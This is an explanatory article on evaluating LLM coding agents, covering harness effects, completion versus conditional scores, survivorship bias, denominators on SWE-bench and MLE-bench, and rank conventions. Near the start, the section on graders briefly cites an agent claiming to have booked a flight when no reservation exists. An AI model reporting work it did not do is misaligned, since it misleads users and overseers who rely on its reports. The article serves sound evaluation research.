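# Reliability versus peak performance in LLM coding agents

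## What a coding agent must do to deliver a usable output

A coding agent is a software system that works on a programming task described in ordinary language, such as a bug report, with little or no human help. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the errors and tries again, then eventually stops and hands over a result. It chooses each step using a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text and code to continue a given text. Developers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in an agreed way. A benchmark can measure how good an agent's results are or how often it produces a result at all, and the agent that scores best on one measure may not score best on the other.

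### Model, harness, environment and grader

A model only takes in and produces text. To change a file or run a test, it needs a second program, the harness. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, reads its reply, carries out any commands in it, and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats an agent as a model plus a harness, with the harness being everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (Sanderson Oliveira de Macedo, 2026) takes an example from the documentation of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. Some researchers also use "harness" for the software that hands out test tasks and collects the grades. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that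 software an evaluation harness to distinguish it from the agent's harness.

The harness can greatly affect whether an agent delivers a usable output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, paired several models with four harnesses and repeated every task four times. They call a run (one attempt by one agent at one task) clean if it ended normally and left something the grader could evaluate, right or wrong. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, the model Kimi K2.7 had 96% clean runs with the harness Pi CLI and 26% with the harness DeepAgents. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a smaller effect on success rates, which were at most eight percentage points apart when they ran two models with three harnesses on 50 tasks. But how runs failed varied with the harness for both models, so they argue for comparing pairs of harness and model rather than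 models alone.

An agent's task environment consists of the project's files, the installed software, the machine and the time limit. The grader is the program or person that examines the result. Anthropic stresses that a grader should check the state of the environment, not only what the agent wrote about it. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For code, the usual grader is a set of tests. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports, a fix passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

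### MLE-bench, a worked example

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) is an OpenAI benchmark built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Each task consists of a description, the data, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. The agent has 24 hours and a machine with one graphics processor to train a model, apply it to test examples whose answers it cannot see, and write the predictions to a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. The file must have a fixed name and be in a fixed folder. If it is anywhere else, the attempt counts as failed.

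The grader ranks the file on the human leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold by Kaggle's rules. In competitions with 1,000 or more teams, bronze means the top 10%. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

During the run, the agent may also send its file to a checker any number of times. The checker returns either a confirmation that the file is valid or an error message, but no score. The agent can therefore check the format before it submits, but it has to estimate the quality of its predictions from data it has set aside itself.

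### The stages of a run

The model must first issue a command or an edit that the harness can read. This step can fail through a garbled command, an edit to a nonexistent line, or no action at all. Zhang and colleagues searched for replies in which Kimi's reasoning included a planned action but the reply contained neither a command nor any visible text. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, 40.5% of the runs with Pi CLI had at least one such reply. Those runs scored barely lower than the other Pi CLI runs, so the empty replies alone cannot explain Kimi's poor results with Pi CLI. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives a sense of how much performance a better harness can recover. With a harness built to narrow the gap between a model's intended action and what the computer executes, the models matched or beat their developers' published scores, within the margin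 of error, in 61 of 66 comparisons.

Then the code has to run. If it produces an error, the agent can read the message and repair the code. The output is lost if the agent never repairs it, or if the error ends the whole run. Chan and colleagues saw agents issue commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, so the system killed the process and the run ended early.

The run must also end within its limits on time, steps and text. Zhang and colleagues counted runtime errors for Kimi on LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks that fill up the model's context window. Out of 300 runs per harness, 6 ended in an error with Codex CLI and 251 with DeepAgents, mostly through timeouts. Agents can also stop too early. Two of the three harnesses in the original MLE-bench experiments tended to do this, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full 24 hours.

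An agent's run can end normally and still deliver nothing. The agent may save the finished file in the wrong folder, or describe a fix without saving it. In the AgentSkillOS benchmark, agents must produce documents and other files at stated locations. Averaged over three models, 89% of Codex CLI runs on this benchmark ended normally, but only 57% left a new file in the required location.

Next, the output must be in a form the grader can read. A table may lack a required column, or a patch (a list of changed lines) may not fit the code it should change. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, working in a harness called AIDE, submitted a file in 98.4% of its MLE-bench runs but a valid file in only 82.8%, so the grader rejected the file in about one run in six. Agents could freely use a checker to validate their files, but the logs showed that they did not always do so, even though their instructions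 encouraged it.

A readable result can still be wrong, which is what most people think of as a failed task. Correctness is a matter of degree on MLE-bench, where o1-preview beat the median human competitor in 29.4% of runs and won a medal in 16.9%. The grader can also be at fault. Anthropic describes a test that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. After Anthropic's staff fixed several such problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark containing that test rose from 42% to 95%.

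Finally, the user has to be able to accept the work. Otherwise, somebody has to redo a job that looked finished. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) identifies three possible causes: the task description may leave out what the user wanted, the test environment may differ from the real one, or the checker may be unreliable. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) graded code both by running it and by reviewing it against the original request. Their grader, an AI agent, agreed with human annotators in more than 95% of cases. When agents had to set up the software, write the fix and write the tests in one go, the fixes of the best overall model, GLM-5.1, earned 89% of the possible points for running correctly and 62% on review. No model did all three jobs without a fault in more than 14% of cases.

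The best agents fail in the early stages much less often than they did in 2024, at least on MLE-bench. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) presents a system that submitted a valid file on all 75 tasks and won medals on 76% of them, with 48 hours per task instead of 24. On other benchmarks, agents still often fail early. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI solved more of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, than any other pair, but more than a quarter of its runs there were not clean.

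### What to divide by

Three quantities distinguish these losses. All three depend on which runs end in a valid output, meaning one the grader can read and score, whether or not it is correct. The completion rate is the share of all runs that end in a valid output. The conditional score is the average score over only those runs. The delivered score is the average over all runs, normally counting a run without a valid output as zero. The following ten runs are invented. Each is an attempt at a different task and scores one if the result is correct and zero otherwise.

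| Run | What happened | File submitted | Valid output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | The solution works | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | The grader reads the file, but the answer is wrong | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | The file lacks a column and the grader rejects it | yes | no | no |
| 8 | The code crashes and writes nothing | no | no | no |
| 9 | Time runs out | no | no | no |
| 10 | The harness cannot read the model's commands | no | no | no |

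The agent got three tasks right. That is 30% of the ten runs (the delivered score), 43% of the seven that submitted a file, and 50% of the six with a valid output (the conditional score). These percentages differ only in their denominators. The completion rate is 60%, since six of the ten runs produced a valid output.

Now suppose a second agent produces a valid output in all ten runs and gets four right. It scores 40% whether we count every run or only those with a valid output. The first agent scores higher than this if we count only the tasks it finishes (50%), but lower if we count all the tasks it was given (30%).

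Published benchmark results differ in what they report. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports both a medal rate and a valid submission rate, which measures completion. *Praxist* (2026) keeps attempts without a final score in the denominator and counts them as earning no medal. The benchmark's public code page, *mle bench*, marks many leaderboard entries as having incomplete sets of runs that their developers filled with failing scores.

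The average score for clean runs can be much higher than the average for all runs. On AgentSkillOS, MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI had 44 clean runs out of 120. Those 44 averaged about 95 points out of 100, while all 120 averaged 36. On the 45 bug-fixing tasks, counting all runs instead of only clean ones reverses the order of two harnesses for the same model. With DeepAgents, it had 86 clean runs out of 180 and fixed the bug in 46 of them (53%). With Codex CLI, it had 127 clean runs out of 180 and fixed the bug in 55 of them (43%). Over all 180 runs each, the success rate was 25.6% with DeepAgents and 30.6% with Codex CLI.

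This reversal depends on Zhang and colleagues' strict rule that a run must end normally to count as clean. Ten more DeepAgents runs left a correct patch but ended abnormally. The benchmark's official scoring accepts those ten and puts DeepAgents ahead by about half a point. Anyone who reports a completion rate has to decide whether to count a run that crashed after the work was done.

An agent can lead on the tasks it finishes and still fail its user, who needs a result from every task and cannot tell beforehand which ones the agent will finish. An average over finished tasks leaves out the failures. A score that counts every run is still inadequate if it rewards only the very best results. *MLE-World* (2026) compares the plain AIDE agent with a variant named Fusion on MLE-bench tasks. Plain AIDE won gold in 11.8% of runs, against 5.9% for Fusion. But Fusion submitted valid files more often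 (96.1% against 78.4%), and on average it beat a larger share of the human entries, by 10.4 percentage points. A user who needs a decent predictive model every time would do better with Fusion.

### Two meanings of peak performance

"Peak performance" can mean the quality of an agent's work when a run finishes. The conditional score measures this and leaves out runs that delivered nothing. The term can also mean the best result from several attempts at the same task. A best-of-several score ignores all the other attempts, including any that finished but were wrong.

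The gap between an agent's best attempt and its average attempt varies widely. In 2024, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of MLE-bench competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted (pass@8). MiniMax M3 with the OpenCode harness solved 62.8% of the 45 bug-fixing tasks in an average run and 82.2% at least once in four runs. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) was much steadier. It won a medal in at least one of three runs in 72.0% of MLE-bench competitions, and *Pro$^2$ Agent* lists its average per run as 70.2%, so it must have won medals in nearly the same competitions each time.

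A best-of-several score is useful to a user only if someone can tell which attempt is best. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) therefore distinguishes self-selection, in which the agent submits the version that did best in its own checks, from oracle selection, in which the researchers pick the version with the best score on the hidden test, which no user could do. The choice can go wrong even in a single run. Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o work for 100 hours per competition and, every hour, graded the solution AIDE had picked as the best so far. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE's selection method was imperfect.

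## How the score on finished tasks differs from the score on all tasks

The conditional score leaves out lost runs. If an agent finishes mostly easy tasks, the score can also be higher than it would be if the agent finished every task equally often. A short formula separates these two effects.

### The formula

Suppose an agent gets the same number of runs at every task in a benchmark, and a run without a valid output scores zero. For task $t$, let $c_t$ be the share of runs that end in a valid output and $q_t$ the average score of those runs. The delivered score on the task, which is the average over all its runs, is then $c_t q_t$. For example, if eight of ten runs end in a valid output and those eight average 0.5, the delivered score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The delivered score on the benchmark is the mean of $c_t q_t$ over all tasks.

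The mean of a product equals the product of the means only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. The covariance measures how far they move together. For each task, take the amount by which $c_t$ exceeds its mean, multiply it by the amount by which $q_t$ exceeds its mean, and average the results over tasks. With a bar for the mean over tasks,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,q) = \overline{(c_t-\bar c)(q_t-\bar q)} = \overline{c_t q_t} - \bar c\,\bar q .$$

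Rearranging this gives the delivered score:

$$S_{\text{all}} = \overline{c_t q_t} = \bar c\,\bar q + \mathrm{Cov}(c,q).$$

The conditional score, which pools the finished runs, is the delivered score divided by the completion rate $\bar c$:

$$S_{\text{finished}} = \frac{\overline{c_t q_t}}{\bar c} = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,q)}{\bar c}.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average quality of the agent's finished work when every task counts equally, including tasks it rarely finishes. Pooling the finished runs shifts the score from $\bar q$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(c,q)/\bar c$, the survivorship bias. This bias is positive if the agent fails mostly on tasks where its work would have scored badly, negative if it fails mostly on tasks it would have done well, and zero if its failures are unrelated to the quality of its work.

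The score on all tasks is $S_{\text{all}} = \bar c \times S_{\text{finished}}$, where $\bar c$ is the share of runs that finish. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the two scores is $(1-\bar c)\,S_{\text{finished}}$, so it can't exceed the share of runs that don't finish. If an agent finishes 99% of its runs, its score on finished tasks is at most one percentage point above its score on all tasks, whichever runs it doesn't finish.

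### Two agents of equal skill

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B each attempt five easy and five hard tasks, with ten runs per task. Both average 0.8 on the easy runs they finish and 0.3 on the hard runs they finish. Both finish every easy run, but B also finishes every hard run, while A finishes only two in ten.

A earns 40 points from its 50 easy runs and 3 from the 10 hard runs it finishes, for a total of 43 points, or 0.72 per finished run and 0.43 per run overall. B earns 55 points from 100 runs, so both of its scores are 0.55. A leads by 0.17 on finished runs and trails by 0.12 on all runs, although neither agent is better than the other at any task. In the formula, A has $\bar c = 0.6$, $\bar q = 0.55$ and a covariance of 0.10, so the bias term, $0.10/0.6 \approx 0.17$, accounts for all of its lead on finished runs.

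The table adds two more agents with the same skill and the same completion rate as A, which differ only in where they fail.

| Agent | Finishes easy tasks | Finishes hard tasks | Completion rate | Covariance | Conditional score | Delivered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 60% | +0.10 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
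| D | 20% | 100% | 60% | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Agent C has no survivorship bias, so its score on finished tasks is a fair measure of its skill. Its score on all tasks is still far lower than B's because 40% of its runs don't finish.

B could even be better than A at every task and still have the lower conditional score. If B averaged 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, its conditional score would be 0.70, below A's 0.72. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because the two scores average over different mixtures of tasks. Easy tasks make up five in six of A's finished runs but only half of B's.

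### What surveys can and cannot teach here

The same bias term appears in survey statistics, where people who never answered take the place of unfinished tasks. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, show that the error of a sample mean equals the covariance between being in the sample and the outcome, divided by the share of the population in the sample.

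Adding more runs to a benchmark makes the score on finished tasks more precise but does not remove its bias. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an example of the same problem in survey data from the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between appearing in the data and voting for Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but that was enough to make answers from 2.3 million people no more accurate than those of a random sample of about 400.

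The comparison with surveys is limited because a crashed run has no score, while a person who ignores a survey still has an opinion. If an agent never finishes a task, $q_t$ is undefined for that task. Since $c_t$ is zero, any value can be substituted for $q_t$ without changing the delivered score or the conditional score, but the choice does change $\bar q$ and the covariance. Estimating the bias requires finding out what the agent would have scored, for instance by rerunning the failed tasks under easier conditions. Even when an agent finishes some runs of a task, the crashed runs may have been heading for worse results than the finished ones, and $q_t$ does not capture this because it covers only finished runs.

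### A retry that measured the bias

*FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) comes close to such a measurement. It tested eleven models on writing short Python functions that compute properties of mathematical objects such as permutations and graphs. Each model had one attempt at each of 2,329 tasks and could not use tools or run its code, so the study tests models rather than full agents. A task counts as solved only if the function is correct for every hidden test object.

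In the first pass, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced no usable code for 671 tasks, mostly because it used up its output allowance on hidden reasoning before writing an answer. Dan then reran those tasks with a larger limit of 6,400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This time the model produced programs for 567 of them and no output for the other 104.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks with code | Tasks solved | Solved, of tasks with code | Solved, of all 2,329 tasks |
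|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1,658 | 1,064 | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| Retry of the 671 failures | 567 | 62 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Both combined | 2,225 | 1,126 | 50.6% | 48.3% |

The model solved nearly two thirds of the tasks it finished at first, but only about one in nine of those it finished on the retry. The tasks it first failed to finish were clearly harder. That makes sense if harder problems lead to longer reasoning, which is more likely to hit the limit.

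Of the 2,225 tasks that eventually got a program, 74.5% were finished in the first pass and 50.6% were eventually solved. The covariance between finishing in the first pass and solving the task is 0.101. Dividing it by 0.745 gives a survivorship bias of 13.6 percentage points, which equals the difference between the 64.2% solve rate on tasks finished in the first pass and the 50.6% rate on all 2,225. The correlation between finishing and solving is about 0.46, roughly ninety times as strong as the one in the election example. Another 104 tasks never got a program. Including them would make the bias 15.8 points if the model would have failed them all and 11.4 if it would have solved them all. Because the retry had a higher limit, its results only approximate what the first pass would have produced.

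With the retry, GPT-5.4-mini solved 62 more tasks, which made it more useful. Its delivered score rose by 2.7 points, but its conditional score fell by 13.6 points. A developer who watched only the conditional score would have mistaken this improvement for a serious regression.

The other ten models produced code for at least 99.3% of tasks, and their scores on covered tasks were at most 0.3 points above their scores on all tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, solved 49.3% of all tasks and 49.6% of those it covered. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4-mini on all tasks and slightly lower on covered tasks, even after the retry.

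These small gaps depend on what counts as finished. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a coverage of 99.8%, but 548 of its programs contain syntax errors and cannot run. Some of these come from cases where the model reached its length limit before answering, and Dan graded whatever code appeared in its reasoning. Treating the 548 as unfinished would raise the model's conditional score from 49.3% to 64.5%, while its delivered score would stay at 49.2%. Conditional scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks that define "finished" differently.

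### Fusion against plain AIDE

*MLE-World* makes the same kind of comparison between plain AIDE and its variant Fusion, using full agents and graded scores. MLE-World itself is a small language model trained to predict what a program will print when it runs, including error messages and the program's own estimate of its score. Plain AIDE writes a program, runs it, and writes the next. Fusion writes four candidate programs at each step, reads the predicted output of each, and combines them into a new program, which it then runs. Each agent had three eight-hour runs at each of 17 MLE-bench tasks, or 51 runs per agent, and the same model wrote the code for both.

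| | Plain AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions, of 51 runs | 40 (78.4%) | 49 (96.1%) |
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 |
| Gold medals, share of all runs | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Gold medals, share of valid submissions | 15.0% | 6.1% |
| Mean percentile, valid submissions | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| Mean percentile, all runs | 36.9 | 47.2 |

The percentile is the share of human entries that a submission beats, and an invalid submission gets zero. Fusion leads by 10.4 points across all runs but by only about two across valid submissions, so most of its lead comes from finishing more often. The difference in completion rates, multiplied by the average of the two systems' scores on valid submissions, accounts for about 8.5 points of the lead. The other two or so come from higher scores on valid submissions.

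Plain AIDE won six gold medals and Fusion won three, a small difference given that a single run moves the gold rate by two percentage points. Three of plain AIDE's golds came from one task, detecting insults in online comments, where the human leaderboard has only 50 teams and a place in the top five earns gold. The six agents in this experiment won gold with 17 of their 18 submissions to that task, while no agent won gold on 12 of the 17 tasks. Plain AIDE did worse than Fusion among valid submissions that didn't win gold, where its 34 submissions averaged about the 38th percentile and Fusion's 46 averaged the 46th.

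The large percentile gap is not well established. In a later experiment with twelve hours per run, Fusion submitted a valid file in every run and averaged 47.5, while plain AIDE did so in 84.3% of runs and averaged 45.4. The difference of 2.1 points has a standard error of 3.1, so it may well be chance. Dividing plain AIDE's average by its completion rate gives about 54 for its valid submissions, compared with Fusion's 47.5. With more time, plain AIDE made up most of the points it had lost through failures. Fusion also had an advantage in both experiments because its predictor had learned from about half a million earlier program runs on the same 17 tasks.

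A third agent, UCB, can be used to check for survivorship bias without repeating any runs. It also writes four candidates, but picks the one with the highest predicted score after adding a bonus for uncertain predictions. In the eight-hour experiment, its 45 valid submissions averaged 51.1, two points above Fusion's, although it trailed Fusion by about two points over all runs. *MLE-World* matches the two agents' runs by task and repetition. In the 44 pairs where both made valid submissions, the agents were nearly tied, averaging 52.1 and 52.2.

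UCB's higher average over valid submissions therefore comes from the runs it is missing. Fusion submitted a valid file in five pairs where UCB did not, and the published averages imply that Fusion's mean percentile in those five was about 22. These poor results lower Fusion's average, while UCB's average leaves out the corresponding runs.

Matching in this way compares the quality of finished work fairly, but only on tasks that both agents finish. It cannot replace the delivered score because, like the conditional score, it excludes UCB's failures.

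### Pooling runs or averaging tasks

Some scores for finished work average the valid runs within each task and then average over tasks, instead of pooling the runs. If every task has at least one valid run, the result is $\bar q$, without the covariance term.

In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four agents built models that predict medical outcomes, and each agent attempted 15 tasks three times. Scores run from 0 for uninformative predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Only AI Scientist v2 submitted invalid files, in 12 of its 45 runs. It scored 0.355 with those runs counted as zero and 0.467 with them left out.

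Pooling AI Scientist v2's 33 valid runs instead gives $0.355 \times 45/33 \approx 0.484$. If the agent had a valid run on every task, the 0.017 difference from 0.467 is the survivorship bias, which is small next to GPT-5.4-mini's. AI Scientist v2 seems to have failed only slightly more often on tasks where it scored badly. Most of the gap between 0.355 and 0.467 comes from its 12 invalid runs, which score zero. The choice of averaging method still affects whether it ranks above AIDE, which had no invalid runs and scored 0.474, between AI Scientist v2's 0.467 and 0.484.

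Averaging by task only works with repeated runs. With one run per task, as in FindStatBench, a task whose run doesn't finish drops out of the average, which brings back the full survivorship bias.

### How tasks drop out of the denominator

A published score can unintentionally cover only finished tasks instead of all tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) studies how to grade patches without running them. It uses the public results of fifteen systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human reviewers. That should make 7,500 patches with test results, but 201 were missing. Gerek and colleagues state in their November paper that they calculate solve rates by dividing by the number of patches each system published, not by 500. The last column below divides by 500 instead.

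| System | Patches published | Tasks solved | Share of published patches | Share of 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 439 | 203 | 46.2% | 40.6% |
| Gru | 497 | 226 | 45.5% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4o | 447 | 116 | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| MCTS-Refine-7B | 461 | 116 | 25.2% | 23.2% |

Honeycomb loses almost six points and falls behind Gru when the score covers all tasks instead of only finished ones. SWE-agent with GPT-4o and MCTS-Refine-7B solved the same number of tasks, but their scores on finished tasks differ by 0.8 points because one published fewer patches. The choice of denominator hardly matters for the study's main question, whether the grading method ranks good patches above bad ones on the same task, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the study's solve rates to compare agents.

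Dividing by 500 can also be wrong, because it counts every gap as a failure. Of the 201 gaps, 138 are patches the systems never generated and 2 are empty patches, which a user would experience as failures. The other 61 are missing test logs, where the system may have written a good patch and someone failed to publish the record. If nothing is known about a system's gaps, we can only give a range for its true rate. For Honeycomb, that range runs from 40.6% if every missing patch was wrong to 52.8% if every one was right.

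Faults in the testing equipment also reduce the number of tasks counted in a score. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-4.1* reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 23 problems whose solutions could not run on the company's machines. OpenAI said the score would be 52.1% if those problems were counted as zero. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5 was scored on 477 tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and later Anthropic models on all 500, while Epoch AI's own tests use 484.

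Exclusions of this kind probably do little harm. They depend on the machine rather than on the agent's work, so there is less reason to expect the missing tasks to be the ones it would have failed. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5 Mini, whose score on the benchmark's public leaderboard would move from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out. Counting GPT-4.1's 23 missing problems as zero is therefore likely to understate the model. (OpenAI itself has since stopped using the benchmark for its most advanced models, for reasons it gives in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, among them tests that reject correct solutions.)

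Researchers can also exclude tasks before the first run. *MLE-World* uses 17 tasks from a set of 22 and drops the other five because its agents rarely made progress on them. On four of these, between 2% and 12% of the recorded programs ran cleanly and wrote a submission, compared with 39% on the tasks it kept. This makes sense for an experiment about search methods, which needs tasks where the search can make progress. But it removes the tasks on which agents were most likely to deliver nothing, so even the figures for "all runs" make the agents look more reliable than they would on the full set.

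Two benchmarks from October 2026 have explicit rules for missing results. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) counts every run without a passing final submission as a failure, including two in which the provider of Gemini 4 Argon refused the request. This is realistic for users, since a refused task is still not done. *Async-RBench* (2026) scores wrong answers and exhausted budgets as normal, without a retry, but repeats a run under the same conditions if it was lost to a documented infrastructure fault. If the result is still missing after that, the benchmark excludes it from the average instead of counting it as zero, and reports how many tasks and runs the average covers.

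## How leaving out failures distorts rankings

Leaderboards often rank agents on each task, with 1 as the best, and then order them by their mean rank across tasks. This helps when tasks use different scales, such as accuracy on one and prediction error in dollars on another, because only the order on each task matters. But a run without a valid output can't be placed in that order, so whoever compiles the ranking has to decide how to treat it. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes that many benchmark studies don't report this decision.

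### Four conventions and one example

At least four conventions are possible:

- The own-task rank averages an agent's ranks over the tasks it finished. The ranking on each task includes only the agents that finished it.
- The common-task rank uses only the tasks that every agent finished.
- The failures-last rank uses all tasks and places an agent that didn't finish a task behind all those that did. Agents that fail the same task share the average of the remaining places.
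- The pairwise win rate compares the agents two at a time on every task and counts a failure as a loss. If both fail, each gets half a win.

Suppose agent A finishes only three of ten tasks but ranks first on each of those three. Agents B and C finish all ten, and B always ranks ahead of C. The ranking is therefore A, B, C on three tasks and B, C on the other seven.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
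| Own-task rank | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Common-task rank | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Failures-last rank | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Pairwise win rate | 30% | 85% | 35% |

A is first by own-task rank but last by failures-last rank, where third place on seven tasks gives it an average of $(3 \times 1 + 7 \times 3)/10 = 2.4$. Neither B's nor C's average rank changes between the two conventions.

The win rate puts the agents in the same order as the failures-last rank. This always happens, since an agent's rank on a task is one plus the number of rivals ahead of it. With $m$ agents and a win rate of $w$,

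$$\text{mean rank} = 1 + (m-1)(1-w).$$

For A this gives $1 + 2 \times 0.7 = 2.4$. One advantage of the win rate is that it can be broken down by opponent. A loses to B by three tasks to seven, whichever other agents are included.

If A wins every task it finishes in this example, it needs to finish four tasks to pass C on the failures-last rank and seven to pass B. But its own-task rank is 1.0 even if it finishes only one.

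### How absent rivals improve the ranks of the others

A's seven failures also improve the mean ranks of B and C by 0.7 each, although neither did anything differently. If A had finished and won all ten tasks, B's mean rank would be 2.0 and C's would be 3.0.

Here the benefit is equal, so B stays ahead of C. The ranking becomes misleading when agents face different rivals. Suppose a strong agent D finishes only tasks 1 to 5 and comes first on all of them. E finishes the same five tasks and comes second on each, so its own-task rank is 2.0. F finishes only tasks 6 to 10 and comes first on each, so its own-task rank is 1.0. G finishes all ten but always comes last among the finishers. E and F never finish the same task, and both beat G on every task they finish. F looks better only because D failed on tasks 6 to 10.

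Mean ranks depend on the other entrants even when nothing is missing. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example in which two algorithms are tested on 20 datasets. One is 80% accurate on the first ten and 50% on the rest, and the other is the reverse. Compared alone, they tie. When three more algorithms are added, the two have mean ranks of 2.5 and 4.0 (with 1 as the best), and the usual test for mean ranks finds the difference significant. This happens because all three new algorithms rank between the two on the first ten datasets and none do on the other ten, so the first algorithm finishes four places ahead when it wins but only one place behind when it loses.

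A developer could exploit this by entering several weaker versions of the same agent. When a rival loses, it drops below all of those versions, but when the developer's main entry loses to that rival, it drops only one place. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared, such as the sign test, which counts how often each one wins. Ranking failures last doesn't remove the dependence on other entrants, because a rival that fails a task leaves the finishers' ranks as they would be if it had never entered.

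### Auto-MD-bench

Auto-MD-bench (Zhou et al., October 2026) reports ranks both with and without failed runs, so the effect can be checked on real agents. Its tasks include predicting how long cancer patients survive, which patients die in intensive care, and when a patient is about to develop sepsis. The benchmark compares four agents. Codex is a general coding agent, and Autoresearch is Codex with instructions to try one change at a time and keep it only if it helps. The other two, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, search through many candidate programs. All four used Qwen3.8 Flash and had 12 hours per run.

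| Agent | Valid runs, of 45 | Score, failures as zero | Score, valid runs only | Mean rank, failures as zero | Mean rank, valid runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 45 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Autoresearch | 45 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| AIDE | 45 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 2.93 | 3.13 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 33 | 0.355 | 0.467 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

Leaving out AI Scientist v2's invalid runs improves its mean rank from 3.67 to 3.47 as well as its score. AIDE never failed, but its mean rank slips from 2.93 to 3.13. The order of the four agents doesn't change, whether by score or by rank. (On another benchmark, NatureBench, the leader does depend on what score a failed run receives.)

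Leaving out failed runs moves AI Scientist v2 from fourth to third place on three of the 15 tasks and AIDE from third to fourth, which shifts each agent's mean rank by 0.20. One of the three is a breast cancer task on which AI Scientist v2's two valid runs averaged 0.72 and AIDE's three runs averaged 0.50. Counting AI Scientist v2's failed third run as zero lowers its average to 0.48, just below AIDE's. On the other six tasks where AI Scientist v2 had failures, it came last either way.

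These ranks penalize failures less than the failures-last convention does. Zhou and colleagues average an agent's three runs before ranking, so one failed run lowers the agent's average but doesn't automatically put it last. But the order is stable mainly because AI Scientist v2's finished work was usually weak too. Even without the failures, it scored below 0.487, the score of the simple baseline models that the benchmark's developers trained for comparison.

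The estimate of 0.017 for AI Scientist v2's survivorship bias holds only if the agent had at least one valid run on every task. It met this condition, with three valid runs on six tasks, two on six and one on three. If its scores had not covaried with its share of valid runs across tasks, its delivered score would have been $0.467 \times 0.733 \approx 0.342$ instead of 0.355. The bias comes from the three tasks with a single valid run, where AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.34, compared with 0.50 on the other twelve.

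AI Scientist v2 even comes first on one measure, calibration error, which is how far a model's predicted probabilities are from how often the events happen. Its mean calibration error was 0.072, followed by 0.075 for Autoresearch, 0.086 for Codex and 0.128 for AIDE, where lower is better. These averages include only valid runs. Counting failures as zero would distort the ranking further, because a calibration error of zero is a perfect result.

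### Why ranks hide the level of success

The same difference in rank can reflect a small or large difference in score. In Auto-MD-bench, first and last place are three ranks apart on both the main sepsis task and one of the intensive care tasks. The best and worst raw scores were 0.446 and 0.181 on the sepsis task, but 0.893 and 0.889 on the intensive care task.

Ranks can also hide whether any of the competitors succeed. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, study benchmarks that restart an agent from a point where it has failed and test which action best gets it going again. They prove that two actions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of winners as two actions with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Here are the possible outcomes if each action is tried once:

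| Outcome | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 | Probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first action succeeds | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only the second action succeeds | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both succeed | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Both fail | 0.02 | 0.72 |

In both cases, the first action wins 18% of the time, the second wins 8%, and they tie 74% of the time. But the ties are nearly all shared successes in one case and nearly all shared failures in the other.

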